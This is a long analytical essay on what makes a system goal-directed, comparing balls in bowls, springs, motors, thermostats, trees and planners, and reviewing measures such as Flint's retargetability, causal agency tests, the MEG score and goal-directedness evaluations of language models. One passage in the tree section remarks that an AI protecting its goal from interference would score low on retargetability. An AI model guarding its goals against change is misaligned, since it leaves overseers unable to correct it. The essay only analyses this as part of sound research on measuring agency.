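Sliding the scale of the motor's sensor and moving the anchor of a spring shift the target equally, but only the scale belongs to a controller distinct from the mass and can be shifted without touching anything that bears a load. This difference suggests a structural test. An optimizer may need a part that corrects the error and can vary independently of what it corrects, and a target that someone can change without rebuilding the machine. The ball seems to have neither, since its displacement determines the restoring force and the shape of the bowl determines the target.

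### Nagel's independent variables

According to Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Nagel required a goal-directed process to be plastic and persistent, and the variables that control it to be independent over their normal range. Bedau states the independence condition as requiring that any value of one variable be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. Nagel expected the ball to fail this condition.

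Bedau considers several answers to the question of which variables must be independent, and finds a problem with each. If any two independent variables are enough, his temperature-sensitive pendulum counts as goal-directed. If two independent restoring forces are required, his pendulum with a magnet still counts. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the pendulum with a magnet, but it also excludes Nagel's own example of the water in a mammal's blood, because the kidneys and the muscles respond to the blood, not to each other. A more natural reading requires the force that deflects the system to be independent of the force that restores it. Bedau objects that the two forces balance in any goal-directed system that works properly, so this reading excludes most of the systems it should include.

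That reply works only for a settled system, because the forces don't balance before then. When someone starts to push a ball at the bottom of the bowl with 1 newton, the restoring force is still zero. For both the ball and the motor, the push and the restoring force can have any values at a given moment. The bowl ties the restoring force to the displacement, so the condition should concern those two. But the motor's control law ties its force to the position and velocity of the mass just as firmly.

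Nagel replied to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield that the connection between the spread of the arms on Watt's governor and the speed of its steam engine comes from the way the engine is built, not from a law of nature. If someone detaches the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. Nagel accepted that if a law of nature did link the two, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* adds that whether two variables count as independent depends on the laws known at the time, which Nagel saw as an honest admission about the state of science. This is still odd, because physicists could then change whether an engine has a goal by discovering a law.

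Bedau's more damaging objection is that the shape of a bowl is not a law of nature either. If someone slices off the sides, the marble's displacement no longer determines a restoring force. A spring can even be unhooked from its mass without damaging either one, just as a governor can be disconnected from its engine, and then any length of the spring is compatible with any position of the mass. Taking the machine apart therefore doesn't distinguish regulators from springs.

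### A part with its own state

We could instead require the correcting part to be independent while the machine is running, which means it must have a state of its own. The governor has one because its arms take time to move, and so does the integral controller, because its accumulated sum can have any value when the mass is at a given position. An ideal motor that imitates a spring and damper fails this test, because the position and velocity of the mass determine its force at every instant. But the vibration absorber passes, although it is only a small weight on a spring, and so does an ordinary spring if we describe it in enough detail to include the waves along its coils.

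Biologists need a similar distinction, because almost everything in a cell affects everything else. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2016) separate two ways an organism withstands perturbations. In dynamic stability, the network of processes that makes and maintains the organism absorbs the change. For example, if a compound accumulates, the reactions that consume it usually speed up. Regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that modifies how the network runs. The subsystem's activity must be dynamically decoupled from the network's, meaning it follows its own dynamics and is not just one more step in production. Bich and colleagues call this second-order control.

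They illustrate it with bacterial chemotaxis, in which receptors steer the cell toward food without digesting it, and with the *lac* operon, a group of genes that *E. coli* uses to import and break down the sugar lactose. A repressor protein normally binds to the DNA and keeps these genes off. When lactose enters the cell, a derivative of it binds to the repressor, which detaches from the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes. The repressor itself doesn't digest anything. Biologists can show that the control is separate from the digestion by adding IPTG, a synthetic molecule that also releases the repressor but that the cell can't break down. The cell then makes the enzymes even when there is no lactose.

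The separation is a matter of degree, however. One of the operon's own enzymes makes the lactose derivative that releases the repressor, and the network under control also supplies the materials for the repressor. The requirement comes from an account designed to explain how organisms control themselves, and when applied to machines it would unexpectedly favour an adjustable shock absorber, which has no target position of its own, over the motor on the level track, which has one. The shock absorber's computer changes the friction of a suspension that would still work at a fixed setting, which resembles second-order control. The motor has no such underlying process to modify, because nothing else holds the mass in place.

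### The reference signal

Powers focuses on a reference signal inside the system. A control system compares what it senses with this signal and acts to reduce the difference. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button at, say, 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the system's goal.

Engineers draw the reference signal as an arrow that enters the system from outside, because the user of an artificial device supplies it. Powers complains that psychologists copied such a diagram from Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and mistook the arrow for a sensory stimulus. He argues that an organism's internal processes set its reference signal, and that nobody outside has access to it. He regards "purpose" as another name for this signal.

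An observer can detect it only indirectly, as the value of the input that the organism prefers. In Powers' algebra, this is the value that the input takes when there is no net disturbance. By that definition a mass on a spring has a preferred value too. The spring's force is

F = −k(x − a),

where a is the position at which the spring is slack, and an undisturbed mass with some friction settles at x = a. Powers expected an adjustable constant in a system's response to provide the observable evidence of an inner purpose. The spring's equation contains such a constant, which anyone can adjust by moving the anchor.

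The difference must therefore lie in what adjusts the setting. People in Powers' tracking task could choose both the bar's position and which quantity to control. When one stick moved four bars at once, subjects could steady any one bar or keep two level. Nothing inside a spring makes such choices. But if an optimizer's setting has to come from inside it, an ordinary cruise control doesn't qualify either, because the driver picks the speed. A programmable thermostat that lowers its own setting at night would qualify, though it needs only a clock and a short list of numbers to do this.

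A reference signal also helps identify the goal of a system that never reaches it. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses machines that keep overshooting because nothing damps their feedback, and Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. An engineer may be able to read a machine's goal from its memory. The motor that responds too late and makes the swings grow, for example, still contains the position at which it was supposed to hold the mass. The cat's goal is harder to identify because an observer has to infer its reference signal from what it succeeds in maintaining, and it has not succeeded in anything yet.

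Nagel had reason to avoid relying on hidden settings because, according to *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program that controls it. A structural test can distinguish two machines that move alike, but it requires inspecting their internal parts.

### How small is a tiny change?

Flint's essay on optimizing systems describes two structural properties, duality and retargetability. Duality is the degree to which a system can be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. Retargetability is the degree to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Flint's robot, which moves a ball to the bottom of a valley, scores high on both. Changing a few of its memory cells could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint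 thinks that, in general, no microscopic change to a ball and a valley without a robot will send the ball to a different place.

In the program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², such a change can be as small as one binary digit. Replacing the 2 that is subtracted from x² with a 3 (10 with 11 in binary) makes the program find √3, which moves the target from about 1.414 to 1.732. Other small changes break the program. Reversing the direction of each step, for example, sends estimates between −√2 and √2 toward zero and makes those outside that range grow in size without limit.

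Size alone doesn't exclude the bowl, though. If a ball weighs 10 newtons and its bowl has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, moving the lowest point by 10 centimetres requires a tilt of nearly 6 degrees. If the same ball sits in a dish a metre wide and an eighth of a millimetre deep, raising one edge by a tenth of a millimetre moves the lowest point just as far. But a sideways push of a thousandth of a newton, about the weight of a tenth of a gram, also moves the ball 10 centimetres. A slight tilt acts like a sideways push, so a bowl that is easier to reset by tilting is also easier to disturb.

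The spring with a movable anchor avoids this problem. If the anchor moves 10 centimetres, so does the target, however stiff the spring is. Moving the anchor that far is not a microscopic change, but a lever can turn a small movement into a large one. Energy seems a better measure than distance, although a person who moves the anchor slowly enough does almost no work if nothing is pushing on the mass.

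The difference appears when the machine has to move against a load. Suppose a constant push of 100 newtons acts to the right on a mass held by a spring of stiffness 1,000 newtons per metre. The mass rests 10 centimetres to the right of its target. If someone moves the spring's anchor 20 centimetres to the left, the mass ends up 20 centimetres further left, and moving it there against the push takes 20 joules. The spring is stretched as far as before, so its stored energy hasn't changed. The person must therefore have supplied all 20 joules, plus whatever friction removed. A lever would reduce the force needed but lengthen the movement in proportion.

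With the motor, the person only changes a number. Turning a dial might take a hundredth of a joule, and it takes no more when the load is heavier. The power supply provides the 20 joules.

This defines "tiny" exactly, by comparing the energy needed to reset the target with the work the machine then does against the load. A passive machine can't do more work than the energy supplied by the person resetting it, unless it draws on stored energy that must eventually run out. The motor in this example does work equal to 2,000 times the energy used to reset its target, and a heavier load would raise the figure. However, the ratio has no natural threshold, and like the test for an active port, it depends on leaving the power supply outside the machine's boundary.

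The calculation also supports part of Nagel's condition. In the motor, the signal that measures the displacement and the energy that moves the mass take different routes, so tampering with the signal can change how force depends on displacement with almost no effort. In the spring, the same stretched coil both registers the displacement and delivers the force. One reader of Flint's essay noted that someone can make a heating system keep a room warmer either by turning up the dial or by tampering with the sensor so that it reads a lower temperature.

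### Dials without sensors, and sensors without dials

A system can have a target that is reset with little effort even if it has no correcting part. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and its electric heater has a power dial but no thermostat. At 2,000 watts the house settles 10 degrees above the outside temperature, and at 3,000 watts it settles 15 degrees above. A light turn of the dial resets the target, and the mains supplies the energy to heat the house. Nothing measures the temperature of the house, so if the air outside cools by 5 degrees, the house eventually cools by 5 degrees too.

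Conversely, the thermostat in many car engines has no dial. It contains a capsule of wax that melts at around 90 degrees and expands, opening a valve that lets hot coolant flow to the radiator. The capsule is a separate part that senses the temperature and corrects it, using very little of the engine's heat. To change the target, a mechanic has to fit a different capsule. If either device counts as an optimizer, the engine thermostat is the better candidate, because it responds to actual changes in temperature. An easily reset target is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for being an optimizer, although it often accompanies a separate controller.

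### The tree

Flint gives a tree as an example of an optimizing system without a separate engine, so a definition that required a single separable engine would exclude it. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it off at the base, it may sprout a new trunk. No single part of the tree does the growing. Even the DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that feed the cell. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

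He places the tree between the valley and the robot in retargetability, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. This is true of a grown tree, but the tree began as one fertilized cell, and a mutation in that cell would have reached every leaf. In tomatoes, a mutation in a single gene can change leaf shape. So the same plant can be easy to retarget at the start of its life and very hard to retarget later, though it grows as robustly as before.

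A tree also has separate sensing parts for some of its variables. In certain cells of a shoot, heavy starch grains sink to the lower side, and a tilted shoot bends upward in response. Whether a tree has a correcting part is fairly clear for its direction of growth, even if not for reaching full size. One reader of Flint's essay argued that a tree could still be an agent without a distinct optimizing part, since it presumably has to model its surroundings to some extent.

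Engineers can make a machine resemble the tree in this respect. Suppose three computers control a motor, and the motor follows the majority. A saboteur would have to change the target stored in two of them, or in 501 if there were a thousand. The backups make the motor better at holding the mass at its target, so it would be strange to say that they make it less of an optimizer. Another reader raised a similar difficulty for duality. Flint expects a system with a distinct engine to withstand changes to the object but to break easily when someone interferes with the engine, yet a well-designed AI should survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data. Retargetability partly measures how exposed a goal is to interference, so a system that protects its goal well will score low.

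The test is more reliable if it requires only that some part sense a variable and direct a much larger flow of energy to correct it. This distinguishes the motor from the spring, and it allows a tree to have many regulators without a central one. Every thermostat also passes. In a simple room thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch. The device has a separate correcting part and a dial, but it can only turn the heater on or off, and its wiring fixes which it does when the temperature is low.

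## Would an optimizer act differently if its actions had other effects?

Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and get no further. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), contrasted them with Romeo, who also takes the straight path to Juliet when nothing is in the way. If a wall separates them, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. The filings have a fixed path, and accidents determine whether it leads to the magnet. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed," James wrote, and the path can change without limit. Flint's robot differs from the rolling ball in the same way. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but a capable enough robot would lift the ball over it.

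A barrier is a different kind of disturbance from the pushes in input-to-state stability (ISS). Suppose the bowl has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a fixed wall 10 centimetres to the right of the bottom. A ball released 30 centimetres to the right of the bottom comes to rest against the wall, which holds it there with a force of 1 newton. The ISS bound still holds if we treat that force as a steady push. But if the bowl were twice as steep, a steady push of 1 newton would displace the ball only half as far, whereas the wall would hold the ball in the same place by pushing back with 2 newtons.

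To get past the wall, the ball would first have to rise. If it weighs 10 newtons and the wall is 20 centimetres high, that takes 2 joules, and the ball had only 0.45 joules at release. Romeo also has a quantity that shrinks as he goes, the length of the shortest open route to Juliet. A new wall changes that length and therefore his direction, but it doesn't change the ball's potential energy at any point in the bowl, so the ball keeps pressing in the same direction.

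However, a detour alone is weak evidence that a system is an optimizer. Water behind a dam rises until it spills over the top, though it only ever flows downhill. Unlike the water, Romeo changes course because walking straight ahead would no longer bring him to Juliet.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency".

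The main example for the agency test is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It sets off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it sets off to the right, and 30 per cent of the time if it sets off to the left.

1. List the variables, which here are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the direction is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism of the final square is the chance of slipping.
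2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the ice now makes it slip three times in four, the odds swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts setting off to the left.
3. Make the same change again after cutting the action off from all its effects. If the policy still responds, it is not responding for the sake of what the action does, and the variable is not a decision.
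4. To find the goal, cut each candidate off from everything it influences. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the final square, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so the final square was only a means. The mouse still adapts to where the cheese is, because the cheese is what it is after.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The strongest is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real mice don't. But imperfect adaptation can still be very informative. In simulations from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an observer watches how a doctor's treatment policy changes when someone intervenes on the patients' diseases. From those changes alone, the observer can work out with high accuracy how two hidden diseases affect each other, even when the doctor adapts rather poorly.

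### The ball, the motor and the thermostat

The ball has no obvious action, so we have to assign it one. The best candidate is the restoring force, and its "policy" is how that force depends on the ball's position. The bowl's shape determines this policy. Stronger friction would make the same force produce slower motion, but it wouldn't change the bowl's shape or the policy, so the ball is not an agent by this test.

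A more demanding change is to reverse the effect of the force. Swapping two wires does this for the motor that imitates a spring and damper. The motor then applies kx + cv instead of −kx − cv and drives the mass away from the target. With a mass of 1 kilogram, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a damping coefficient of 1 newton-second per metre, a displacement of 1 millimetre grows to a metre in about two seconds.

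A real spring can appear to pass the test. If we connect it to the mass through a lever that reverses direction, the mass still returns to the target, because the spring's energy is still lowest there. For a given displacement of the mass, the spring now pulls its own end of the lever the opposite way, as an adaptive controller would. But the lever has reversed both the effect of the force and the direction in which the spring stretches, and the test requires changing them separately. No passive linkage can reverse the force alone, because it would have to supply energy as the mass moved outward. The spring therefore doesn't pass, though an observer who overlooked the change in stretching direction might think it did.

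A program could retrain the motor's controller by trying the control law with each sign for a short time and keeping the sign that holds the mass closer to the target. If someone swapped the wires, the program would pick the other sign, and the mass would then behave as before. If someone unplugged the motor, both signs would do equally badly, and the test would not favor either. By this definition, the controller and its retraining program together are therefore a very simple agent, but the controller alone is not an agent.

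Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about thermostats. The house from the previous section loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 10 degrees outside and someone has connected the house's 3,000-watt heat pump backwards, the pump cools the house. A thermostat set to 20 degrees still switches the pump on when the temperature falls below 20 and leaves it on, so the house settles at −5 degrees. If the designers had known about the reversal, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with the process that created it.

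The same goes for most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They adapt to what their actions do during training, but generally stop once training ends and the policy is frozen. Animals can have frozen policies too. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea, and near a lit road many crawl inland. Natural selection fitted the policy to dark beaches, and a hatchling can't revise it in the few minutes it has.

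If the test also covers the process that created an object, these cases pass, but so does the bowl. Someone who shapes a bowl so that marbles collect in the middle would have shaped it differently if marbles rolled uphill, just as the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if its actions had other effects. In both cases the maker adapts, and the finished object does not.

It is also easy to build a thermostat that passes the test. An extra wire could signal whether the pump is heating or cooling, and a switch could reverse the thermostat's response to match. Whether its policy then adapts depends on which variables we include in the model. If we include the signal, the thermostat follows a single fixed rule with two inputs, but if we leave it out, the rule appears to change with the effect of the action. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this objection in general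 form in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although two of them also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism, so essentially the same causal model may or may not contain an agent, depending on how it is written.

### Agent or device?

The causal test also requires someone who can interfere with the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to judge from observed behaviour alone. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain a system mechanically or as if it chose its actions rationally in the light of beliefs and desires. In their scheme, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a goal plus the actions that best serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. An observer who starts with even odds computes

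P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over the goals on the observer's list and weighted by each goal's prior. M_d is the same average over the devices.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a frozen policy can be an agent on this account, but not under Kenton's test.

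In the experiment, a triangle moved through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead, which gives 4²⁴ rules. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. Going straight to a balloon favoured the agent explanation by over 900 to one. A trip that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one, which favoured the agent explanation only when the possible agents could change their goals along the way.

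### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares the system with imaginary agents that all have the goal but differ in competence. For one choice among n actions, an imaginary agent in situation s picks action a with probability

p(a | s) = e^(β·E[U | a, s]) / Σ e^(β·E[U | a′, s]), summed over all n actions a′.

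Here U, the utility, is a number that expresses how well the outcome meets the goal, and E[U | a, s] is its expected value after action a. The number β sets the competence. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always chooses the best action. At each level of success, these agents are as random as they can be, which explains the "maximum entropy" in the name. The score is then

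MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p(a | s) + ln n,

with the average taken over what the real system does. For a series of choices, the contributions add up, and the utility of each choice has to include its later consequences.

If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time when it could go either way, so does the best-fitting agent, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour that can't affect the utility. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse's score a minus sign instead.

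In one of their experiments, a simulated agent always crossed a windy grid with a cliff along one edge optimally. Its score fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 16.8 when the goal covered three, because more policies reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The bowl is an extreme case. If we treat the direction of the ball's first kick as its action, every action ends with the ball at the bottom, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse near a black hole that swallows it whichever way it runs. A wide basin makes a system a better optimizer by Flint's definition, but under this measure it removes the evidence that the system is optimizing.

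### A falling ball and a planner

We can compare the ball with a planner like Romeo, say a small drone with a map, by placing each above the floor of a shaft and letting it move down, up, left or right. In half the trials the way down is clear. In the other half a ledge blocks it, and only a move to the right leads to the floor. The ball always moves down or presses against the ledge, while the planner moves down when it can and right when it can't.

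Without ledges the two behave identically. Both always choose the only move that reaches the floor, and both score ln 4, or 1.39. With ledges, the planner still scores 1.39, but the ball makes the right move only half the time. Writing y for e^β and giving the floor a utility of 1, an imaginary agent makes the right move with probability y/(y + 3) and each wrong move with probability 1/(y + 3). The ball's average is then

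½ ln y − ln(y + 3) + ln 4,

which is largest at y = 3 and comes to 0.14. The ball still scores above zero because it reaches the floor in half the trials, and a random mover would do so in only a quarter.

We could also measure how well a preference among directions predicts the moves, regardless of their effects. The ball scores 1.39 with or without ledges, since it always goes down. The planner scores 0.69, since it goes down half the time and right half the time.

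| | No ledges | Ledge in half the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, goal of reaching the floor | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Planner, goal of reaching the floor | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Ball, preference among directions | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Planner, preference among directions | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column quantifies James's contrast between a ball that keeps to a direction and a planner that keeps to an end. In the left-hand column, where nothing blocks the way, the two can't be told apart. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that actually occur, so it misses a difference that would appear only if a ledge were in the way. They also warn against scoring a system by its own actions, because any system that always responds to a situation in the same way can then get the maximum score. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed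 a language model is toward the text it writes.

Comparing agents with devices gives a similar result. With one device, "always move down", and one agent, "reach the floor", given the same allowance for mistakes, the odds are still even after ten clear trials. After five clear and five blocked trials, the odds are about 61,000 to one that the ball is a device, and the same that the planner is an agent. But if we add the device "move down if the way is clear, otherwise right", it fits the planner as well as the goal does. The goal fits clearly better only when the obstacles are varied. With ten kinds of obstacle, each requiring a particular one of the four moves, there are about a million possible rules, and only one of them matches the planner.

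Even then, the goal is the shorter description partly because the observer doesn't count the calculation that turns a goal into moves. Orseau and colleagues warn that leaving this calculation out may make everything look like an agent under some ways of weighting the devices. For those cases they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

### What else could the ball have done?

The ball's score of 1.39 also depends on the four moves we assigned to it. If falling is its only move, then n = 1 and the score is ln 1 = 0. If we instead assign it 360 directions, and only straight down leads to the target, one fall scores 5.9, even though the ball itself hasn't changed. We can check at least part of the planner's list of moves, because the planner does move right when it meets a ledge, but the ball only ever heads downward, so its alternatives exist only in our description.

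Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. Since the stone can't move, its best possible behaviour is indistinguishable from random behaviour. They accept that MEG may already handle this case, because a system that can't affect the cheese scores zero. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agents much more broadly, based on whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and its behaviour as the solution to a decision problem with hidden facts. One can consistently interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the world, although those actions occur only in the interpretation.

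The choice of outcomes matters as much as the choice of actions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the cheese is missing from the list of variables, their procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency always depends on such choices, including where the system's boundary is drawn. It holds that two plausible sets of causal variables can lead to different conclusions about whether the same system contains an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

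These arguments show that a score has meaning only after someone states the actions, outcomes and situations it refers to, but they don't make it a matter of taste after that. Anyone who allows the four moves, treats the floor as the goal and includes ledges in half the trials will get 0.14 for the ball and 1.39 for the planner. The experimenter can also make the mouse's goals easier to tell apart by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first.

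### Measuring language models

A language model that acts in a simulated world has a definite list of actions, and its instructions state a goal. Its failures are harder to interpret, because they may come from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

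R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result that its abilities allow. For example, if random stacking gives towers of 15 centimetres and a model averages 16 but could build 17, it scores one half. For a ball that can do only one thing, all three results are the same, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The researchers estimated R_c by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 per cent. All eight models tested, which dated from early 2025 or before, measured each block fewer times during a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Most models fell short of a full score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet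 and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouragement in the instructions narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In another task, similar to the night-time damage to Flint's builders' wall, the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the other tasks also tended to rebuild more. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general tendency, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

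In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in grids that resemble the planner's shaft. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions as the ball does.

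Two of their experiments come close to the causal test. In the first grid, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door before it could reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. The second grid had no door, so a fully adaptive agent would have ignored the key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of the runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. So its policy responded strongly to what the key could do, but it was still somewhat drawn to the key when the key did nothing.

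Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A move that looks aimless on the real grid may therefore be a sensible step toward the goal's position on the map. A record of the moves alone would not show this.
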